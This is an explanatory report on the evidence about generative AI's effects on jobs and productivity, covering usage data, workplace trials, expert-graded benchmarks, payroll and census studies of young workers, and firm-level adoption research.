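Anthropic also sorts conversations by how people work with Claude. It classes a conversation as automation if the user hands over a task with little input, as in "translate this document", or only asks for corrections to the result, and as augmentation if the use is more collaborative. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that automation made up 77 percent of use by businesses that build Claude into their own software, compared with about half on the Claude website. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) found slightly more augmentation in both kinds of use.

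These shares depend heavily on the product. People who write a blog post in the chat window typically go through 13 rounds with Claude, according to Anthropic's survey report. In Claude Code, a tool that works through a job by itself, the typical user writes one prompt. Since more work is moving to such tools, delegation may be growing even if its share in the chat window is steady.

The labels classify conversations and provide little information about what happens to the person. If someone asks Claude to redo an email four times, the conversation is labeled automation, even though she is still doing her job.

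### Trials with support agents and programmers

In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer support agents at a large software company. The company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies, rolling it out in stages, so the economists could compare agents who had it with agents still waiting for it. The study covered many months in a real workplace, though it was not quite a randomized trial.

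Agents with the assistant resolved 15 percent more problems per hour. The least skilled and least experienced agents gained about 30 percent, while the best agents became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell a little. This is probably because the assistant had learned from the best agents' conversations, so they had little to learn from it. Agents with two months' experience who had the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't.

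Zheyuan Cui, Mert Demirer and colleagues found something similar among programmers. They pooled randomized trials at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, with 4,867 developers in all. Developers with access to a coding assistant completed about 26 percent more tasks, and junior ones gained the most.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, got a different result in 2025. Sixteen experienced developers did 246 real tasks in software they knew well, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. The developers took 19 percent longer with AI but believed it had made them 20 percent faster, which is a good reason to distrust surveys in which people estimate their own gains. When METR repeated the trial with newer tools, returning developers were about 18 percent faster with AI, though the margin of error included no effect. Many developers held back tasks they didn't want to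 do without AI, so the repeat trial probably missed the work where AI helped most.

All of these tools are now old. The support assistant ran on a version of GPT-3. The results still matter because economists built forecasts on them. Acemoglu assumed a saving of 27 percent, the average of 14 percent from an early version of the support study and 40 percent from an experiment by Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang on professional writing. A 15 percent gain is a saving of only 0.14 in logs, less than half the lowest starting value that Korinek and colleagues use.

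### AI graded against experts

Trials measure a person working with AI, while newer tests grade what AI produces alone. The best known is OpenAI's GDPval, which Brand and Burnham (2026) describe in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*. Experts wrote 1,320 tasks, 30 for each of 44 occupations, in the nine industries that add most to American GDP. One task is to prepare a price quote for a buyer of medical equipment. The average task takes a professional about seven hours. Other experts compare the AI's work with the professional's and choose the better one or declare a tie.

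When GDPval came out in September 2025, GPT-4o won or tied 13.7 percent of comparisons with experts and GPT-5 just over 40 percent, as Tangermann reported in *OpenAI Releases List of Work Tasks It Says ChatGPT Can Already Replace*. In April 2026 OpenAI reported 84.9 percent for GPT-5.5 and 80.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.7. Since then, OpenAI's launch announcements have not included a new score against experts. *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports results from a version of the test that ranks models against one another, and *GPT-6 Astra* has no GDPval score.

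Brand and Burnham point out that a GDPval task comes with everything needed to do it, so nobody has to ask the client for clarification. Other tests include some of the difficulties that GDPval leaves out. Mercor's APEX-Agents sets tasks in banking, consulting and law among folders full of irrelevant files. The Remote Labor Index uses projects that clients paid freelancers to do, such as animations and floor plans, and counts how often AI's work is at least as good as the freelancer's. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) chose the tasks in *GDPx* from fields where they expect AI to earn the most, including chip design, law and finance.

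| Test | Average human time | Earlier top score | Newest top score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 7 hours | 74% (February 2026) | 84.9% (April 2026) |
| APEX-Agents | 2 hours | 30% (February 2026) | 75.5% (late 2026, revised test) |
| Remote Labor Index | 29 hours | 2.5% (at release) | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5) |
| GDPx | not given | none | 12% (early November 2026) |

The newest APEX-Agents score comes from Mercor's own *APEX Benchmarks* page, and the Remote Labor Index scores come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. A score of 12 or 85 percent mostly reflects how hard the makers chose to make their test. The direction of change is more informative, and scores rose in less than a year on every test that has two to compare.

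### What it costs to check

A professional who lets AI try first still has to check the result and redo the work if it isn't good enough. Her expected time is

time = checking + (1 − success rate) × doing it herself

Suppose a worker has AI attempt a seven-hour GDPval task, spends one hour checking the result, and does the task herself if the AI failed. If AI succeeds 85 percent of the time, she needs about 2 hours on average instead of 7. For a 29-hour freelance project with four hours of checking and a success rate of 16 percent, she needs more than 28 hours on average, so AI saves her almost nothing. Time savings can therefore stay close to zero for years while models improve, then rise quickly.

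The formula optimistically assumes that she catches every failure. In one Remote Labor Index project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was malformed. A reviewer would have to open the 3D file to notice. GPT-5.5's success rate was 17.9 percent according to an automated judge built by the Center for AI Safety, but 6.3 percent according to human judges. People will have to check this kind of work until machines can.

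AI can fail by leaving out something important. *DAYJOB* (2026), from Surge AI, a company that makes tests for AI, describes a tax case in which Anna has moved out of her condo and wants to know whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. An AI agent correctly told her that either date would preserve a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains, but it didn't mention that she would lose the break if the sale slipped past August 2027. A human adviser might be held responsible for that omission, and neither an exposure rating nor a trial measures the value of that responsibility.

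### Faster workers and fewer jobs

A trial gives AI to people who already have jobs and measures how much more they do. If the company hires fewer people the following year, the trial won't show it. Whether it will hire fewer depends on how much more customers buy when the product gets cheaper. If wages are the only cost and the firm passes on the whole saving, then

change in jobs ≈ (price elasticity of demand − 1) × productivity gain

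where the elasticity is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 percent. Take the 15 percent gain of the support agents. If customers have a fixed number of problems, the elasticity is zero and the company needs 13 percent fewer agents. At an elasticity of 1 it needs as many as before, and at 2 it needs 15 percent more. The trial result is identical in all three cases. Customers are unlikely to have more problems just because help is cheaper, so support is probably near the bad end for workers. Software may be nearer the good end, since many firms want more of it than they can afford.

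The effects on growth and distribution are also uncertain. If demand grows, a 15 percent productivity gain leads to extra output. If it doesn't, employers spend less on wages, and the level of competition determines whether customers or owners get the savings.

### Tasks and whole jobs

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better within five or ten years. Chicago Booth Review revisits this prediction in *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (November 2026). American regulators have cleared more than 500 AI products for medical imaging, and radiologists are scarcer than ever. Besides reading scans, radiologists compare them with the patient's history, decide how urgent the case is, talk to colleagues and sign the report. Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu argue in their book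 *Messy Jobs* (2026) that most jobs are similar bundles of tasks that somebody has to do together.

Radiology is a good argument against turning exposure ratings directly into job losses. But it is also a favorable example, because an aging population needed more scans while the software was improving. Without that growth in demand, hospitals might have kept the job intact and employed fewer radiologists.

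Economists also disagree about how AI's effects on individual tasks combine to affect employment. In Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb's model, employment may not change until AI has reached every task in a job. Menaka Hampole and colleagues find that higher average exposure to AI reduces demand for workers, but less so when the exposure is concentrated in a few tasks, because workers can then do more of the others. Neither result suggests much protection for data entry keyers, whose job is mostly one task.

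A firm can also change which tasks make up a job. For example, it can have AI answer simple support questions and leave angry customers and unusual cases to people. The job of support agent then survives, but the work is harder and there are fewer agents.

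## Payroll and government records since 2022

Ratings and trials do not show whether firms now employ fewer people in the jobs that AI can do. Payroll records and government surveys come closest to showing this, because they count people in work whether or not an employer mentions AI. They are much better for detecting a change than for explaining it, and most of the dispute has been about explanations.

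### Weak hiring and low unemployment

American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when forecasters had expected them to add about 90,000, according to Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*. Unemployment still fell to 4.0 percent, because people left the labor force, which consists of everyone who works or is looking for work. It shrank by about 178,000 in the month and by 1 million over the year. Hourly wages rose 3 percent in twelve months while prices rose 3.7 percent. (The pay figures behind the labor share, which show a small real gain, also include benefits and bonuses.)

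Economists disagreed about the report. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called it very strong because almost everyone who wants a job has one, leaving firms few people to hire. Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union called it "shockingly weak" and described a "low hire, low fire" market. People with jobs tend to keep them in such a market, but a first job is hard to find. New graduates would therefore struggle even without AI, which makes it harder to identify AI's effect in the evidence that follows.

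### How the Canaries study measures the gap

The most widely discussed evidence on AI and jobs is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford, first published in August 2025 and revised a year later. Their data come from ADP, the largest American payroll company, whose clients employ over 26 million people. The study covers only firms that appear in the records every month from January 2021 to June 2026, which gives between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month. They match each job title to an occupation and sort the occupations into five groups by how much of their work a language model could speed up (the β rating). They repeat the analysis with data on actual use of Claude.

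Across all ages, employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. It grew by about 4 percent in the group of occupations most exposed to AI. The study's first finding is therefore that AI has not caused widespread displacement.

The picture changes for workers aged 22 to 25. In the three less exposed groups their employment grew by about 10 percent, and in the two most exposed groups it fell by about 11 percent. If employment in the exposed jobs had kept pace, it would have gone from 100 to 110. It went to 89 instead:

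shortfall = 1 − (89 ÷ 110) ≈ 19 percent

Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the exposed occupations fell 11 percent, which accounts for a little over half of the 19 percent. The rest reflects growth in other occupations, so the 19 percent is not the share of young people who lost their jobs. Total employment of the age group in the sample was about 2 percent lower than in November 2022. The exposed occupations held 57 percent of the group's jobs at the start, so the fall there lowered the total by about 6 points, and growth elsewhere offset about 4 of them.

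The measure also assumes that the less exposed jobs are a fair baseline, and they may not be. Suppose that 57 of 100 young workers have exposed jobs and 43 don't, and that three people who would have become programmers become nurses instead. Exposed employment falls from 57 to 54 and the rest rises from 43 to 46. The formula then gives a shortfall of 11 percent, although everybody has a job. Some of the measured gap could come from such shifts, which hurt the people concerned only if the job they take is worse. These shifts probably aren't the main part of the gap. Employment in the less exposed jobs grew by 5 to 16 percent in every age group, with no clear order by age, so the 10 percent growth among the young doesn't look like the result of young workers moving away from exposed jobs.

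Older workers in exposed jobs have done better, with employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups growing by about 10 percent. But workers in their late twenties also fell behind, though by less than the youngest. In the sample that starts in 2021, workers aged 26 to 30 in the most exposed occupations were about 7 points behind those in the least exposed, compared with 19 points for those aged 22 to 25.

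### Why the headline went from 13 to 16 to 19 percent

The study's 19 percent figure isn't directly comparable with its earlier results, although newspapers have reported them as one series. The first version gave a relative decline of 13 percent, with data to July 2025. The second, in November 2025, gave 16 percent, with data to September. Both figures came from a statistical model that compares exposed and unexposed workers within the same firm, so a firm that cuts all its staff at the same rate doesn't count as evidence about AI. The 19 percent comes from the simple comparison above, which doesn't adjust for firms.

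On the simple measure, the shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025 and 19 percent in June 2026. On this constant measure, the gap grew by 4 points, compared with the 6 that the headlines suggest. Figures from the public dashboard that the team runs with ADP show a similar trend. Employment of the youngest workers in highly exposed jobs fell 2.8 percent in the year to April 2024 and has fallen by more than 4 percent a year since (Lichtenberg 2026, *‘It’s not going away’*).

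In their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen write that better matching of job titles to occupations left the raw pattern much the same but made the within-firm estimates more sensitive to how they set up the model. Those estimates still point to a decline among young workers, but their precision varies from sample to sample. The within-firm comparison is therefore now less reliable than the raw one, although it was the stricter test.

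### Less hiring, with pay unchanged

Since 2022, hiring and departures have both slowed for workers of every age. Hiring of young people slowed more in occupations exposed to AI than in others, while their departures fell at least as much in exposed occupations as elsewhere. If firms were replacing junior staff with software, departures should have risen. The gap in young workers' employment between exposed and other occupations therefore comes mostly from reduced hiring rather than layoffs. However, a study of California unemployment insurance claims, cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, found signs of more layoffs among exposed workers with degrees.

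Unemployment insurance in the United States generally goes to people who have lost a job after earning wages for some time, so graduates still looking for their first job usually don't qualify.

The declines occur mainly in occupations where people hand whole tasks to Claude. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in an occupation's automation, and the effect shrank steadily with age. Where people mostly use Claude as a helper, young workers' employment didn't fall, and employment of workers over 40 grew slightly faster. Brynjolfsson and colleagues consider this age pattern their most direct evidence that AI is responsible, since interest rates or remote work wouldn't obviously produce it. They suggest that AI learns written knowledge most easily. Consistent with this, entry-level employment has grown slowly in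 occupations that rely on written knowledge, while experienced workers' employment has grown faster in those that rely on practice. The entry-level pattern disappears once they account for education, so it is hard to tell whether it comes from reliance on written knowledge or from these being graduate jobs.

Base pay has hardly responded to AI. Salaries followed similar paths in more and less exposed jobs, and starting pay for young hires showed no clear relation to exposure. The records could miss some changes in pay because they exclude bonuses, commissions and shares, which are larger in the well-paid, highly exposed occupations than in others. Employers also rarely cut salaries in the short run, so a weak job market tends to reduce headcounts before pay.

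The Census Bureau working paper *Graduating into Disruption* (2026) reports much worse results for earnings. Among new graduates whose majors are most exposed to AI, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings fell by 13 percent. This is compatible with the unchanged salaries in payroll records, because part of the fall in earnings comes from graduates taking jobs in lower-paying sectors. Payroll records for junior analysts can show a steady salary, but they miss graduates who would have become analysts a year earlier and now work in shops.

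### The doubts, and the replies to them

Occupations exposed to AI differ from the rest in many other ways, including higher pay, more graduates, and more jobs that people can do from home. Any of these three differences could have hurt young workers after 2022 for reasons unrelated to chatbots, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues re-estimated the gap between the most and least exposed occupations after adjusting for each. The figures below are for workers aged 22 to 25 at firms that have been in the ADP records since 2018.

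| Adjustment | Gap in employment growth, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points |
| Remote work | −15.2 points |
| Share of college graduates | −9.1 points |
| All three together | −8.0 points (margin of error includes zero) |

Economists at Google argued that rising interest rates explained the weak hiring, since the Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT. This was the first objection to the study. Adjusting for sensitivity to interest rates barely changes the estimate, largely because the most rate-sensitive occupations, such as construction, have little exposure to AI. But the measure of sensitivity comes from years before 2020 and mainly captures industries that make goods, so it may miss how higher rates affected software firms, which had relied on low rates to hire. The study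 addresses this concern better by also leaving out technology firms and computer occupations altogether, and the gap remains.

The evidence on remote work is more contested. Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that accounting for it considerably weakens the link between AI exposure and junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied their method as closely as they could to the payroll data and still found the link. The results probably differ because Lambert and Schindler used job adverts and professional profiles on social media. Researchers have not yet settled which source measures junior hiring better.

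Adjusting for education shrinks the gap the most, cutting it in half. In the sample that starts in 2021, it cuts the gap from 19 points to 6, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. If AI is best at what colleges teach, then the jobs that graduates do are the ones it affects. Comparing those jobs only with one another would hide most of the effect, and the larger number would be right. If something else hurt graduates, such as the pandemic's disruption of schools and universities, the smaller number is right. The data can't show which explanation is correct, although one finding favors AI. Among occupations with few college graduates, the exposed ones also lost young workers, and the gap reaches workers up to age 30.

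Employment in the occupations most exposed to AI boomed during the pandemic, when office staff, unlike waiters, could work from home. Young workers' employment in these occupations, relative to the least exposed ones, rose about 13 points above its 2018–2019 level by mid-2020 and then fell by about 30. The decline began well before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that other research has found the same. But they argue that the first 13 points of the fall, complete by that month, only reversed the boom. The next 17 took relative employment below its pre-pandemic level, which they argue is more than a return to normal would explain.

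The reply is strong against the idea that firms merely over-hired, but weaker against lasting changes from the pandemic, such as remote work, which makes it harder to train beginners. SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?*, a brief by three researchers at Stanford's economic policy institute, finds that with added controls, the drop in employment among entry-level workers isn't notable until 2024. The brief considers other causes plausible for the decline around 2022, when AI could do little. It considers AI a more plausible cause from 2024, when models were better and more firms used them.

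### Do government figures show the same gap?

Compared with the US economy, ADP's payroll records overrepresent large firms, manufacturers and occupations exposed to AI. The study also follows only firms that stayed in the records throughout, which grow faster than average. A young programmer who joins a startup instead of a bank could therefore be missing from the sample despite having a job.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked their result against the American Community Survey, a large annual government survey of households. Between 2022 and 2024, the most exposed young workers fell 13 points behind the least exposed in the ADP data but only 2 points behind in the survey, which is within its margin of error. The two sources show similar gaps in professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points. They differ in education, health care and public administration, where exposed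 young workers did much better than the others in the survey. Part of the difference may come from the Census Bureau's new method of estimating immigration, which changed how it scales the survey up to the whole population. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that the direction of the gap is general but its size may be specific to their sample, and they warn against applying the 19 percent figure to the whole country.

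*You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a Census Bureau paper, provides better support. It uses records that link employers to their employees and include workers' ages and industries but not their occupations, so Tucker ranks industries within each state by exposure. In the most exposed fifth, employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell by a statistically adjusted 12 percent over the ten quarters after ChatGPT appeared, while it held steady in less exposed industries. The main cause was again a drop in hiring, which came almost immediately.

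An immediate drop is hard to attribute to AI because very few firms had changed how they worked by early 2023. Either managers stopped hiring in anticipation or something else happened at the same time. Tucker finds some signs of earlier shifts dating from the pandemic and estimates that interest rates could explain up to a quarter of the relative decline. The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but this was because the number of young employees it is measured against had shrunk. Classifying exposure by industry is also imprecise, since a receptionist at a software company counts as exposed and an accountant at a building firm doesn't.

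Other government data show no crisis among graduates. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked at June, July and August 2026 because graduates look for work in summer and 2026 might be the first year in which AI use was wide enough to have an effect. Unemployment among recent graduates did not spike compared with earlier summers, nor did it rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who say they want a job but aren't counted as unemployed raised the rate by almost 2 percentage points in general, but there was still no significant rise in 2026.

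This is consistent with the weak market for graduates that SIEPR describes, with unemployment among them at 5.6 percent in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years, because a rate can be high without having jumped this summer. It is harder to tell whether the rise has anything to do with having a degree. EPI's *Class of 2026*, from a think tank close to the labor movement, notes that unemployment has also risen for young people who didn't go to college, who have much less exposure to AI. EPI concludes that AI is probably not driving the weakness. That inference holds for young people's unemployment overall, but it is weak evidence about whether AI has also made things worse for a smaller group.

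### Unemployment by exposure

Unemployment has not risen fastest in the occupations most exposed to AI, as it should have if AI were putting people out of work in large numbers. Since 2022 the rate has risen by 0.77 percentage points for the most exposed fifth of workers and by 0.85 points for the least exposed fifth, according to SIEPR's update of a 2025 analysis by Sarah Eckhardt and Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank. According to the brief, this suggests that the labor market is softening in general.

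The comparison is good evidence against mass displacement but weaker evidence about smaller effects. Office workers normally have much lower unemployment than laborers, so the same rise in percentage points is a larger proportional increase for them. If the rate goes from 2 to 2.77 percent in one group and from 6 to 6.85 percent in another (the starting rates are invented), the rise in points is nearly the same, but the first group's risk has gone up by almost two fifths and the second's by a seventh. The comparison also leaves out unemployed graduates who have never had a job, because the government assigns unemployed people to the occupation of their last job. The payroll data suggest that these graduates are losing out.

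Two regional Federal Reserve banks have studied how workers move into and out of unemployment. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak 2026), from the Cleveland bank, directly contradicts SIEPR. It finds that unemployment has risen more since late 2022 in occupations more exposed to AI, especially among the young. The results probably differ in part because the two studies rate exposure differently. SIEPR uses an index from 2021, before chatbots were widely used. Kaymak finds that workers in exposed occupations aren't losing jobs any faster but are taking longer to find new ones, an explanation that matches the payroll evidence.

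In *Aggregate or Structural?*, a study for the Richmond Fed, Borovičková and Macaluso (2026) estimated how much of the general slowdown in leaving unemployment comes from workers exposed to AI. They separated people who are almost always employed from those who are often between jobs, and split each group by exposure. The two kinds of worker usually do well or badly at the same time. Since 2023, however, steady workers in exposed occupations have found it unusually hard to leave unemployment, a divergence they attribute to AI. But these workers are a small share of the unemployed, and they account for at most a third of the overall slowdown between July 2023 and March 2026. Workers with little exposure account for about half.

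The evidence that AI caused the divergence is the weakest part of the analysis. The only similar divergence they find came in the early 2000s, which they link to the spread of personal computers, but the dot-com crash hit the same kinds of office jobs in those years. Their ratings of exposure to AI also date from 2020. Their breakdown of the slowdown is more reliable, and it implies that most of the difficulty in finding work has some cause other than AI, whatever AI's effect on exposed workers.

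The Yale Budget Lab, which regularly updates its analysis, has consistently found no clear effect of AI on the job market. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the lab's October 2026 release found no connection between its measures of AI use and either employment or unemployment. The release also found that changes in the mix of occupations had not clearly followed AI's arrival. A year earlier, Yale and the Brookings Institution had found that such shifts were under way before ChatGPT, according to Built In's *The Job Market Might Be a Mess, But Don’t Blame AI*. The occupational mix is useful for detecting a large upheaval, since millions of people changing occupations would alter it, but it would barely change if firms left a few hundred thousand junior jobs unfilled.

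### The missing jobs

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, a group that former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo helped found, compared the number of white-collar jobs with the number expected from the 2005 to 2019 trend. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that they found about 31.9 million white-collar jobs in the United States, 1.5 million fewer than the trend implies. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say the missing workers "aren't being laid off."

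The fall of 700,000 is a direct count, while the 1.5 million figure assumes that employment would have stayed on its old trend without AI. The report mentions two other possible causes, higher interest rates and the unwinding of hiring during the pandemic. Over-hiring can explain why employment fell from its peak, but it can't by itself explain why employment went so far below the old trend, for the same reason that it can't explain the last 17 points of the gap in the payroll data. High interest rates could, and CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) names them, together with inflation, as something employers are still struggling with. However, high rates would normally hurt construction and manufacturing at least as much, and both added jobs in November. That comparison is imperfect too, because investment in AI accounts for some of the construction.

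Immigration and aging also affect the trend line, which is based on 2005 to 2019, when the labor force was growing. If fewer immigrants arrive and more people retire, employers have fewer people to hire, and total employment grows more slowly even if firms want as much labor as before. A labor force that shrank by a million in a year makes any projection from the 2010s look too high. Weinberg reads the November figures this way, which explains well how job growth can stop while unemployment stays at 4 percent. This reading does not explain the position of young office workers well, because employers should compete for scarce workers and beginners should find work quickly. Instead, wages have not kept up with prices, and Kaymak finds that beginners are waiting longer for work.

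At the moment, we can learn rather little about AI from the total number of jobs and more from the pattern within that total. Neither shows what is happening to output. Andrew Husby of BNP Paribas says the economy is settling into slow job growth, with productivity making up more of the shortfall. If that is right, and if AI is part of the reason, firms are producing more without the juniors they would once have hired, and the gain goes to owners, customers or the staff who stayed. That would be a distribution problem in which those juniors lose out. Employment records can identify the losers but not who received the gain.

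### How small a change the records can detect, and how late

The findings that AI has had no aggregate effect and that young workers are losing out can both be true because the second group is small. Workers aged 22 to 25 are less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and 57 percent of them were in exposed jobs, so they make up under 6 percent of all the workers. Their exposed jobs fell by 11 percent when similar workers elsewhere gained 10, a difference of 21 percent of the starting number:

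0.057 × 0.21 ≈ 0.012

The shortfall is therefore at most about 1.2 percent of total employment, built up over three and a half years in which the total grew by 6 percent. It would be smaller nationally, because the sample has a larger share of exposed jobs than the country does and because some of these young people found other work. In *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, Atkinson and Yamco (2026) of the Dallas Fed find that employment declines follow AI exposure only among younger workers, which likewise suggests a slight effect on overall unemployment.

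Each kind of record gives up something in order to see such a group at all.

| Source | Newest data used | What it can separate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADP payrolls | June 2026, published in August | Age and occupation, every month | Not representative; outsiders can't rerun the analysis |
| Monthly household survey, source of the unemployment rate | November 2026, published in December | Broad groups of workers | Too few respondents for young people by occupation |
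| American Community Survey | 2024, used in August 2026 | Age, occupation and industry, once a year | Long delay; changes in population estimates |
| Census employer records | Mid-2025, published in spring 2026 | Age and industry, nearly all private employers | No occupations; long delay |

If firms laid off a hundred thousand accountants, the layoffs would show up in unemployment claims within weeks and in the monthly unemployment rate soon after. Leaving junior posts unfilled is far harder to detect, because nobody files a claim and staff numbers fall gradually as people retire or move on. Firms can also find this attractive because it avoids severance pay and bad publicity. The Stanford team had some of the best data available, but it first documented the gap in August 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT appeared, and is still debating how much of it to attribute to AI.

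None of these records contains the reason an employer didn't hire. Brynjolfsson and colleagues can't tell which firms in their data use AI, because ADP removes the names. The closest they can get is to compare states by how much people there use Claude. Employment of the most exposed young workers fell by about 19 percent in the states with the highest use, and fell least in the states with the lowest. But the high-use states are largely the ones with the most technology firms, which had other reasons to stop hiring. To get further, researchers have to compare individual firms that adopted AI with those that didn't.

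## Evidence from employers and workers: job adverts, AI adoption and surveys

Researchers need to know which firms use AI before they can compare them with firms that don't, but estimates of adoption among American firms vary widely. The Census Bureau found that 17 to 20 percent of businesses used AI between December 2025 and May 2026, while an Atlanta Fed survey of executives gave about 78 percent in November 2025. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) attributes part of the difference to how firms are counted. The Census rate counts every firm equally, whatever its size, and weighting firms by their number of employees raises an 18 percent rate to 32 percent. Executives also tend to report any use of AI anywhere in the firm.

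Worker surveys give a figure close to the weighted one. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, surveyed about 25,100 Americans in six waves from December 2024 to March 2026. About 30 percent of workers used generative AI on the job in early 2025, and 35 to 40 percent did by the end of that year. The median user spent five hours a week with it, so a firm can count as an adopter even if most of its work is unchanged.

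### Firms that adopt AI were different already

Kharazian and colleagues measure AI adoption from payments rather than surveys. They link data from Ramp, a company that handles corporate cards and bills, to staff numbers that Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, estimates from online professional profiles. A firm counts as an adopter once it has paid AI vendors at least $100 a month for three months in a row. The table compares adopters in the month before adoption with firms that never adopted.

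| | Never adopted | Adopters, month before |
|---|---|---|
| Employees (median) | 27 | 47 |
| Growth in staff over the past year (median) | 1.6% | 6.0% |
| Average salary | $93,847 | $110,346 |
| Engineers as a share of staff | 18.6% | 26.8% |
| Backed by venture capital | 9.5% | 34.0% |

Firms that were growing by 6 percent a year would probably have outgrown the others without any AI, so a plain comparison would credit AI with their growth. The bias can also go the other way, because a firm that needs to cut costs may buy AI and freeze hiring for the same reason. The usual remedy is to compare changes instead of levels:

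effect of AI ≈ change at adopters − change at non-adopters

This comparison works only if the two groups would have moved in parallel without AI. Researchers can't observe that, but they can check whether the groups moved in parallel before AI arrived.

### Danish workers and their tax records

The most precise study of this kind is Humlum and Vestergaard's *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026). Late in 2024 they asked 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, software developers, office clerks and customer support staff, whether they used chatbots and whether their employers encouraged it. They linked the answers to official monthly records of pay, hours and occupation, so they could follow the same people and workplaces from before ChatGPT's release until December 2024.

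Workers who used chatbots with their employer's encouragement earned about 9 percent more than similar non-users, but the whole gap existed before ChatGPT and didn't widen afterwards. The estimated effects on pay and hours are zero, and the margin of error rules out effects larger than 2 percent. This also holds for people who used chatbots every day and for those who said they saved more than an hour a day.

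The study also tests the finding, familiar from American payroll records, that young workers have lost ground in exposed occupations. They lost ground in Denmark too, but no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at the others. The margin of error leaves room for an effect of at most a third of a percentage point on young workers' share of jobs. About 43 percent of workplaces encouraged chatbots, so adoption could account for at most

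0.43 × 0.33 ≈ 0.14 percentage points

of a total decline of about 0.6 points.

About 85 percent of users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks. At workplaces that promoted chatbots, about 17 percent of users had taken on entirely new tasks, such as checking AI's output or, for teachers, spotting homework that AI had written. These are new tasks in Acemoglu and Restrepo's sense, though on a small scale and without extra pay. Humlum and Vestergaard's records of firms' revenue stop in 2022, so it is unclear whether the reorganized work produced more. Pay and jobs may have stayed the same because employers kept the gain or because there was little gain to keep.

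Chatbot users were, however, more likely to have moved into a new occupation, and the pay of those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than that of other employed Danes. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that chatbots help people move into jobs for which they lack experience. But people often change jobs for a raise, so the 12 points don't measure how much AI added.

A comparison between firms misses any effect they all share. If every accounting firm in Denmark hired one fewer graduate because its partners expected AI to do the work, adopters and non-adopters would look the same, and the estimated effect would be zero. Economists call this the missing intercept. Humlum and Vestergaard think the shared effect is small, partly because 99.5 percent of non-users said AI had not affected their earnings. But their survey covered only people who had a job in one of the 11 occupations in 2024,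 so it left out graduates who never got one.

### Two American studies that disagree about juniors

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, find a fall in junior employment at American firms adopting generative AI, an effect that is absent in Denmark. They count a firm as an adopter if it has advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work, which 10,433 of their 281,000 firms had done by March 2025. Junior employment at adopters fell relative to other firms from the start of 2023 and was about 9 percent lower after six quarters, while senior employment kept rising. Adopters hired fewer juniors, and their juniors left at a slightly lower rate than before.

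As in Tucker's Census study, the fall began too early for much automation to have caused it. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that managers cut hiring in anticipation, but acknowledge that they can't test this with their data. If managers overestimated AI, the lost hiring may come back. A second comparison, which aligns firms by the date of their first such advert, is more convincing. It shows no difference in the two years before the advert, then a fall in junior employment that reaches 8 percent after two years.

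Kharazian and colleagues find the opposite. Firms in the top third by AI spending per employee increased their total staff by about 10 percent over the two years after adoption and their entry-level staff by 12 percent, compared with similar firms that adopted later. Firms that spent less show no detectable change.

AI is unlikely to have caused the growth. The heavy spenders had 27 employees on average and paid AI vendors about $34 per employee a month, or roughly $11,000 a year per firm. Employing 10% more staff at these firms' average salary costs around $340,000 a year. A startup that has just raised money will buy software and hire people at the same time, and these firms had already diverged from the comparison group in 3 of the 11 months tested before adoption. The study is better evidence against the narrower claim that firms spending heavily on AI always do without junior staff.

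The two results also describe different firms. Hosseini and Lichtinger's adopters are 3.7 percent of the firms in their data but account for 16 percent of the jobs, so on average they are more than four times the size of the average firm there. Startups could be adding juniors while large companies hire fewer of them, and the large companies matter more for total employment.

### Reading exposure to AI agents from share prices

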